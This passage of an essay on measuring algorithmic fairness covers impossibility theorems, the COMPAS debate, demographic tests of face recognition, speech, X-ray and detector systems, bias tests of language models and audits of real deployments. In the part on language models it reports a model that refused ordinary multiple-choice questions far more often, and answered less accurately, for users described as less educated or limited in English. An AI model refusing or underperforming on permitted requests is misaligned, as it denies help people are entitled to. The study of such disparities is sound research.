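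Chouldechova also shows how a gap in error rates leads to a gap in punishment. Suppose a court gives everyone labelled higher-risk a penalty 12 months longer than everyone else's. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty would be longer for Black defendants than for white defendants by 12 months times the gap in false positive rates, or about 2.6 months on ProPublica's figures. If the label led to help rather than a penalty, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

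### The same conflict in scores

The identity concerns yes-or-no predictions, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by giving a judge the score itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group
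- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who do not have it

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason is short. Suppose people with the outcome have an average score of a, and people without it have an average score of b. In a calibrated group, the average score of all its members equals the base rate:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

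Rearranging gives:

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1 and b is 0, and the left-hand side is undefined.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving everyone the average score would then meet all three, but would be useless for telling people apart. They also stress that the theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of judges would not avoid it.

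A system can still satisfy calibration in its scores and equalized odds in its decisions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. For instance, an organisation can apply a different threshold to each group. The scores would still have the same meaning for everyone, but people with the same score could get different decisions depending on their group.

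### How close a system can come

Nobody needs exact equality, so the size of the unavoidable gaps matters. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, either its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal.

The formula for average scores shows how much accuracy helps. Broward County's base rates are 51% and 39%. If a calibrated score gives reoffenders in both groups an average of 60%, people who do not reoffend must average 42% in the first group and 26% in the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. If reoffenders average 95%, the gap among people who do not reoffend shrinks to 2 points, which many people would tolerate. Elzayn and Goldin summarise 2023 experiments by Bell and colleagues, which found that several criteria can often be satisfied at once if small violations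 are allowed, and that better models make this easier.

Elzayn and Goldin turn this into an equation. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × (the group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

Miscalibration is the difference in outcomes between people from different groups who have the same score. Imbalance is the difference in scores between people from different groups who have the same outcome. Both are weighted sums, with the most weight where there are many people from both groups. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

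A version of the equation for yes-or-no labels can be applied to ProPublica's counts. Black defendants were 66% of the people who reoffended and 55% of those who did not, and the mean squared error was 0.23, so the budget was about 0.026. Differences in error rates account for 56% of it, and differences in reoffending rates among people with the same label account for the other 44%. Northpointe's defence therefore looks a little weaker than the precision figures alone suggest, since 35% of Black defendants labelled low-risk reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants.

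A correction that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only move unfairness from one side of the sum to the other, and one that makes predictions worse increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard corrections to the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total rose. More accurate predictions reduce the total, so for yes-or-no outcomes accuracy and fairness go together more than people often suppose. But a small total doesn't prove that a system treats anyone fairly, because the terms can be positive or negative, and a disadvantage at one score can cancel an advantage at another.

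The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which the outcome could be the share of a debt each person repays. The lender knows only whether a borrower will repay more or less than half, so it predicts 75% or 25%. One group makes up 90% of the better payers and 10% of the worse ones, but within each of these categories, repayment does not differ by group. Average repayment is 70% in that group and 30% in the other, and the predictions are far from perfect, yet the score is calibrated and balanced for both. The example is artificial, and Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility returns if a group's share of people rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the predictions never exaggerate differences between people.

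*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows more generally that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. An auditor therefore cannot establish that a system is fair by reporting that it passed every test on a list. The paper also recovers the result of Kleinberg and colleagues, and derives the best possible trade-off between fairness and predictive power when developers partly remove information about group membership from the data. The more the groups' base rates differ, the more fairness developers must give up to keep the same predictive power.

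### Unequal error rates as a warning

The theorems leave open which equality to give up. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that equal precision is the wrong kind of measure for fairness because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness mostly concerns how the judge should act. She imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We can't tell whether the exam is unfair to men until we know whether its mistakes raise or lower their marks.

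Hellman proposes comparing groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Her argument starts from the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A legal system can express the weight it gives to avoiding wrongful convictions as either a standard of proof or a ratio of errors. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black defendants, everyone would call that discrimination. Hellman thinks that applying Blackstone's ratio to one race and not the other would be just as discriminatory.

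She concedes that we cannot tell directly from the ratios in an audit whether a system does this, because the ratios also depend on the make-up of each group, a problem known as infra-marginality. For example, if police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, far more than ten should go free for each person convicted under the same standard of proof.

Hellman therefore treats a difference in ratios as a reason to investigate. The data may be wrong. She recalls *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma defended the law with statistics on arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan replied that police might arrest reckless young men while escorting young women home. The data may also be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. If Black children attended worse schools and left early,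 and leaving early predicts reoffending, a court that uses the prediction harms them again because of the bad schooling. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

One reply, from the legal scholar Aziz Huq, is to count the effects on everyone in a minority, including people whom a tool protects from crime. Hellman answers by supposing that the exam wrongly gives many well-prepared men low marks, and that less-prepared men who never took it find jobs more easily as a result. That benefit does not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

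Hellman's argument is strongest when there are independent reasons to distrust the base rates, as there are with arrests. It gives less guidance when a disease is simply more common in one group. Equal ratios would not be reassuring either, since a developer could produce them by making the predictions worse for one group.

### Coins, rooms and calibration

The philosopher Brian Hedden takes nearly the opposite view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He considers eleven criteria and argues that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. To test the criteria, he finds a system that is obviously fair and checks which ones it violates.

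Suppose each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A system uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No prediction could be better, and the system does not use the room. Suppose also that each room has 20 people and that the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled.

| | Room A | Room B |
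|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Overall error rate | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The rooms differ on all of these measures except the base rate. Hedden shows that the system violates all ten criteria other than calibration, including Hellman's ratio, which is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Yet it is hard to see how the system has wronged anyone in room B. The system satisfies calibration, so the example doesn't count against that criterion, and Hedden thinks there is a good reason to require it. If the same score meant different risks in different groups, using it would amount to treating people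 differently because of their group.

Hedden's claim is only about whether a prediction is unfair to people because of their group. A court could still use a fair prediction unfairly. He accepts that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and that violating the other criteria may be evidence of a problem. On that last point, he and Hellman are closer than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether a prediction can be unfair before anyone acts on it, and so about whether calibration is part of fairness.

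Critics have questioned the comparison with coins. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. According to the reply's subtitle, morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, whereas a defendant's score comes from what happened to other people with similar records. Hedden himself notes that race, unlike a room, is partly a social creation and affects both how people live and what appears in their records. He replies that one fair system that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not always require it. This is logically right, but it leaves open whether the criterion is a good rule for courts and banks, where no label gives a person's own risk.

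Others doubt that fairness requires even calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is difficult to see why an algorithm should be different. It is also unclear which groups a score should be calibrated for. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants, but it overstated women's risk relative to men's. Anyone who defends COMPAS by saying that fairness requires calibration should accept that it was unfair to women. No imperfect score can be calibrated for every possible group.

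### The worst-off group

The minimax approach instead minimizes the error rate of the worst-served group and allows other groups to have lower rates. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged members of society. People in a badly served group mostly want fewer mistakes made about them, and making the system worse for others does not help them.

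Minimax also avoids the impossibility results, because some system always does best by its standard. If the data are too poor for any model to bring group B's error rate below 40%, a model with error rates of 10% for group A and 40% for group B satisfies minimax. Minimax needs a rule for ties, though, because it ranks a system with error rates of 3.75% and 10% the same as one with 10% in both groups.

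The choice of error matters as much here as for the other criteria. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was wrong about 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, and white defendants had the higher false negative rate. A court could reduce the worst group's false positive rate to zero by flagging nobody, so it has to decide how harmful each kind of error is and who bears the harm. A false positive may keep a defendant in jail for months, while a false negative mainly harms the next victim.

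Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Measuring welfare would suit the concern for the worst off better than measuring error rates, since the same mistake can ruin one person and barely affect another. It is also much harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened to people without the system.

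Hellman's exam suggests an objection to minimax. A group may have the highest error rate because the system gives its members better results than they deserve, and it would be odd to call that group the worst off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one group fares against another, from non-comparative ones. A group that objects only that a better system was available has a non-comparative complaint. Hellman doubts that anyone has a right to the most accurate tool available, but a patient might reasonably claim that right if a hospital sent them home undiagnosed when it could have used a better model.

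## Controlled tests: the same system tried on different groups

The COMPAS figures cover people the police arrested, and the labels come from further arrests, so a gap in error rates could reflect the tool, the police or real differences between defendants. A controlled test removes much of this doubt. The tester chooses people from each group, knows the right answer for each person in advance, runs one system on everyone with one threshold, and compares the groups' error rates. In a test of face recognition, the tester already knows which photographs show the same person and decides how many matching and non-matching pairs to use from each group. Differences in base rates therefore can't produce a gap in false positive or false negative rates.

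A test that uses a different threshold for each group can hide a gap in false positives. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, explain that the vast majority of face recognition systems compare every score with a single threshold, whoever is in the photograph. Most academic studies instead compare groups' false negative rates at the same false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a threshold of 60 wrongly matches 1% of non-matching pairs in group A and 5% in group B. A study that raises B's threshold until its rate is also 1% will report no gap in false positives. The real system, with its threshold still at 60, wrongly matches non-matching pairs in B five times as often as in A, and misses fewer true matches in B than the study reports.

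### Gender Shades and what followed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The researchers ran the tests in April and May 2017 on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Sweden, Finland and Iceland. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-type scale, which the researchers split in the middle into lighter and darker groups.

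| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the product. Comparing only women with men, or only darker-skinned with lighter-skinned people, would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

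*Gender Shades* labels these figures as one minus precision. But Microsoft's figures combine to give the overall rate only if each is the share of a group's faces that the product got wrong, so the paper seems to have swapped two denominators. There is a gap between groups under either definition.

The portraits from Europe tended to be sharper than those from Rwanda and Senegal, which could have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the 437 South African portraits separately, because these were similar in quality and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

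All three companies soon released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's product, which was not in the first test, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft improved its results by balancing its data. The famous 2018 figures from the first test therefore describe products that their makers replaced within about a year, but the improvement on the retest shows that much of the gap was avoidable.

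Newer uses of face analysis still show similar gaps. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* (2026), from the European research project ALFIE, reports a test of six models that detect signs of tiredness in a driver's face. The researchers used about 2,000 images, half of them of drowsy drivers, and ran each model on both the full camera frame and a version cropped to the face. In all twelve set-ups, the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups ranged from 27 to 42 points on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision with the share of drowsy drivers detected. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not show.

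Middle Eastern drivers were often among the worst served, although the researchers note that they were one of the largest groups in the test. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the training data may still have included too few such drivers. Most set-ups also did better on men with beards, perhaps because the models had learned patterns unrelated to tiredness. The two models with the smallest average gaps were close to guessing at random, like the "evenly wrong" system in the hospital example.

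### Face recognition: two kinds of error, two patterns

Grother and colleagues complain that people often cite tests of software that guesses a person's sex as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. A face recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match. The false negative rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that fail to produce one.

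NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other images, NIST used country of birth instead, and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has also run controlled tests of systems that British police use.

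| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between groups | Often 10 to more than 100 times | Usually less than 3 times |
| Race or place of birth | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for East Europeans | In mugshots, highest for Asian and American Indian people and lowest for Black people; in border photographs, higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
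| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and old people | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |
| With good photographs | Large gaps remain | Rates are very low and gaps are hard to measure |

The two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's examples are poor lighting on dark skin and a camera not adjusted for a very tall person. False positives arise when an algorithm gives high similarity scores to different people from the same group. This can happen even with perfect photographs if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces, which fits this explanation. But NIST did not train any algorithms itself,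 so it could not confirm the cause.

The false positive rate depends heavily on which people the tester compares. In a US government study that Grother and colleagues cite, comparing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced a false positive rate about a hundred times as high as comparing strangers at random. Two people paired at random rarely look alike, so a test that used only random pairs would make almost any system look safe. For one part of the 2019 test, NIST compared every image in one set of about 442,000 with every image in another set of similar size, for a total of 195 billion comparisons. It applied the same threshold to every combination of countries.

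Some algorithms that search a whole database had no detectable gap in false positives between groups, including one from NEC that was among the most accurate. This shows that an algorithm can be accurate without a large gap. Grother and colleagues chose not to average results across algorithms because a customer normally buys only one, and they advised buyers to find out how their own algorithm behaves.

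### Fewer errors, but still a large ratio

NIST continues to test new algorithms, and last updated its table of gaps in one-to-one comparisons in March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists took its figures from this table. The best-performing algorithm wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons and East European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000, a ratio of 358. It wrongly matched West Africans as a whole about 17 times as often as East Europeans as a whole.

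| Groups compared | Average ratio of false positive rates, ten best algorithms |
|---|---|
| West Africans to East Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

The most extreme ratios are the least certain, because few photographs show West African women over 65 and dividing one noisy estimate by another increases the noise. The Federation of American Scientists adds that cameras differ between countries, and that a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the reviewers that his company finds ratios between racial groups of about 1.5 in practice. He has a commercial interest in the answer and the reviewers give no data to support it, though it may be right for his company's product.

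Between 2020 and 2025, face recognition errors in comparing two good photographs fell by a factor of three, and the best algorithm now misses only 0.13% of true matches. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold at which 0.003% of comparisons between different people produce a match. Every algorithm therefore has the same overall false positive rate, and an algorithm scores better by missing fewer true matches, which it can do without changing which groups the false matches fall on. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that developers who entered the test had an incentive mainly to reduce false negatives overall.

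A customer can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but this can increase the ratio between the groups' false match rates. As an invented example, suppose that similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 0.5 in group B.

| Threshold | False matches in A | False matches in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 161 | 4.6 |
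| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 294,000 | 11.9 |

People in B are far better off with the highest threshold, although the ratio has more than doubled. The ratio grows because a bell curve falls proportionally faster the further one goes from its centre, and any given threshold is further from A's centre than from B's.

A large ratio may matter little when errors are rare, as with the "rarely wrong" system in the hospital example. But the Federation of American Scientists argues that a high ratio under ideal conditions may predict an equally high one under bad conditions, where errors are common. This is plausible, and the reviewers cite some evidence that gaps grow as the task gets harder. But nobody has a large collection of poor photographs, with names and groups recorded, to test this on.

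The companies' histories suggest that developers can reduce the ratio. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions and had developed some of the 20 best algorithms. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their gaps by region, sex and age over time. Sensetime's gaps had grown, and the other companies' results were mixed. The reviewers measured how consistently each gap rose or fell over time, so a company could score well with a small but steady improvement.

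### When one face is compared with thousands

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds tiny, but many systems compare each face with a whole database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the database produces a false alarm is:

1 − (1 − false match rate)^(number of people in the database)

For small rates, this is roughly the false match rate times the number of people. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. The casino can expect about five false alarms a day if the false match rate is one in a million, and about 100 if it is 20 in a million.

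The risk of a false alarm also depends on who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. By the formula above, about 181 of every 1,000 women searched would set off a false alarm, compared with 8 of every 1,000 men. Women's risk of a false match is 100 times men's in a single same-sex comparison but about 23 times men's in a search, because each man is compared with four times as many people of his own sex.

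NIST now tests searches directly, using a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database produce a false alarm. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so differences in the false match rate would account for the remaining factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the rate of East European women. Grother reports a case in which 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false alarm, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

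NIST points out that these figures do not carry over to other databases. The formula also fails for some algorithms because they adjust their scores to the database or do not compare the face with every entry. A buyer who plans to search a database therefore needs a test of searches as well as single comparisons.

### Speech, X-rays and essays

The same design works for other kinds of system, as long as the tester can establish the right answer. For speech recognition, the right answer is a careful human transcript, and the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error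 rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors, but its rate was still about 1.8 times as high for Black speakers (27%) as for white speakers (15%). The gap remained when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the cause was mainly how the systems processed sounds rather than differences in vocabulary or grammar.

Those systems are now several generations old, and newer ones can make errors that a word error rate describes poorly. An invented sentence in a medical record, for example, can do more harm than several misspelled words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases in about 1% of the recordings tested. It did so slightly more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, possibly because they pause for longer.

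The right answer is harder to establish in medical imaging. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the models classified sick patients as healthy, which they call underdiagnosis. Their paper, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms*, reports that this error was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were higher still for some groups that combine these characteristics, such as Hispanic women.

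Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that problems in the collections could produce the same pattern. For example, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. This is a serious objection because wrong labels can distort the measured error rates. But the pattern has also appeared in newer models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that a model trained on X-rays and their written reports underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than radiologists did, with the highest rates in intersectional groups such as Black women.

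Software that claims to detect AI-written text is a clearer case, because testers can use essays written before such AI existed. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese speakers for an English exam and 88 by American schoolchildren. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the exam essays but almost never flagged the American ones. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the exam essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

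The result does not hold for every detector. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Their training data included many essays by such writers, whereas a teacher who buys a general-purpose product usually can't tell what its developer trained it on. The 2023 figure is a good reason to test each product on the students whose work it will check, but it shouldn't be read as the error rate of today's detectors.

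### Language models: changing one detail

If someone asks a chatbot for career advice, there is no single right answer, so a tester cannot count errors. The tester can instead send the same request twice, changing only a detail that signals a group, such as the user's name. Any systematic difference between the answers must come from that detail. One pair is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The tester therefore needs many pairs, and should also measure how much the answers vary when the request is identical.

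In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. They wrote 32 versions of each case, one with no identity stated and 31 with labels such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income", and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. The medical details were identical in every version of a case, so differences in illness can't explain these gaps. But a gap isn't always a mistake, since homelessness, for example, can be a good reason to keep a patient in hospital. Comparing the models' answers with doctors' judgement is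 therefore more informative than looking at the gap alone.

The result can depend a lot on how realistic the test is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several leading models to screen job applicants. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate removed the gaps between groups. When the researchers added ordinary details, such as a description of the company and its culture, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in the rate of interview offers. An employer who tested a model with a simple prompt and then used it with a detailed one could therefore miss the problem. Names also carry information about age and class, so a difference in how a model treats two names is not necessarily due to race.

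Unlike a name or a label, a dialect only implies a person's group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked for a verdict on each writer in an imaginary trial. The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty for 28% of the first group and 23% of the second. The same models gave mostly favourable answers when asked directly about Black people. Training a model to avoid open prejudice may therefore leave its response to dialect unchanged, and a test that uses only labels would not detect this bias.

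Questions with a known answer allow a more direct comparison, because the tester can check whether a model is equally accurate for different users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of the user before multiple-choice questions. All three models they tested were less accurate for users described as having little education or limited English. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer about 11% of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. That model is now well out of date, but the method works on any model.

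Developers can run such tests on real conversations, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used millions of real requests to examine how ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name. To protect privacy, another language model compared the answers. OpenAI found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. That percentage is a share of differences, not of conversations, so it doesn't directly measure how often users encounter stereotyping. The model that judged the answers agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones, so the results on race are less reliable.

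### Outside the test

A controlled test measures a system under conditions the tester chooses, which may differ from those in which customers use it. The Federation of American Scientists describes an algorithm that missed about 1 in 500 matches between mugshots, but about 1 in 30 when the photographs came from a kiosk. Critics have accused NIST of testing with images that are too good. NIST replies that false positive rates differ between groups even with good images, and that poor images may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm. Grother shows that very small images, 32 pixels by 24, can produce high similarity scores between different people, so poor photographs can cause false matches as well as misses.

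The customer also chooses the threshold for a match. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon objected that the group had used the default threshold of 80%, which was suitable for finding celebrities, when its documentation recommended 99% for police work. It also suggested that the mugshots might have included too many people of colour, which would make false matches more likely for members of colour. Both objections are reasonable, but a police force that kept the default would have had the same errors.

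Many police investigations use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however weak the resemblance, and an officer decides whether any of them matches. If the person is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever group the person belongs to. Grother and colleagues conclude that gaps in the algorithm's false positive rate are irrelevant in such searches, and that the officer's judgement is what matters. But people are worse at recognising faces of other races than of their own, and the Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which people missed many of the algorithms' errors. An officer's review could therefore introduce an error gap that no test of the algorithm would detect.

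## Records of systems in use: what audits of real decisions found

An audit of real decisions uses the records of an organisation that ran the system on real people, at the threshold it chose. It can therefore cover factors that a test of the algorithm alone misses, such as an officer's judgement, a default threshold or an old watchlist photograph, each of which can change who bears the system's errors. ProPublica's study of COMPAS was an audit of this kind.

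However, the system helps shape the outcomes in those records. If a hospital examines only the patients its model flags, nobody learns which of the others were ill (a problem known as selective labels). Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will need emergency care within a year, so a nurse visits every week. If the patient stays well, the record will show a false positive, even if the patient would have needed emergency care without the visits.

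### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* an audit of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that such programmes enrol people with complex medical needs and have limited places. The algorithm is therefore supposed to find the patients who would benefit most. It instead predicted how much each patient would cost, using cost as a proxy (a recorded stand-in) for need. Health systems have good data on costs, and sicker patients usually cost more.

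But costs also depend on who gets treated. Because access to care was unequal, white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, and health systems spent more on them. As Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) summarise in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 places would have gone to Black patients instead of other patients.

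According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A model can do this and still fail one group, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but only $1,500 on patients in group B, who get less treatment. A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the hospital enrols everyone who will cost at least $8,000. In each group, 100 patients have four or more conditions and need the programme.

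| Conditions | Patients in each group | Cost in A | Enrolled in A | Cost in B | Enrolled in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,000 | No |
| 5 | 30 | $10,000 | Yes | $7,500 | No |
| 6 | 20 | $12,000 | Yes | $9,000 | Yes |
| 7 | 10 | $14,000 | Yes | $10,500 | Yes |

An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no errors in either group. Measured against need, the false negative rate is zero in A and 70% in B. The error is concentrated on B, but to see it an auditor needs a better label than cost, which the model was trained to predict.

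*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares three possible labels for this kind of programme (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and reports that records from 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased one. Even a count of chronic conditions has some of the same weakness as cost, because a person who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record.

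Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to establish who chose what the system predicts, which alternatives they considered and why they thought the proxy represented the real goal. Otherwise, an auditor may certify an unequal policy because the model carries it out accurately. This seems right, and a buyer can ask a supplier what a model is trained to predict before anyone collects data. But auditors still need statistics. The evidence that cost was a bad proxy came from comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

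*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the 2019 findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the health care industry's progress since then on KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* He thinks the context around the data decides whether a tool is useful and fair. The case he studied illustrates this, because the cost figures were accurate and misled only people who took them for a measure of illness.

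### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

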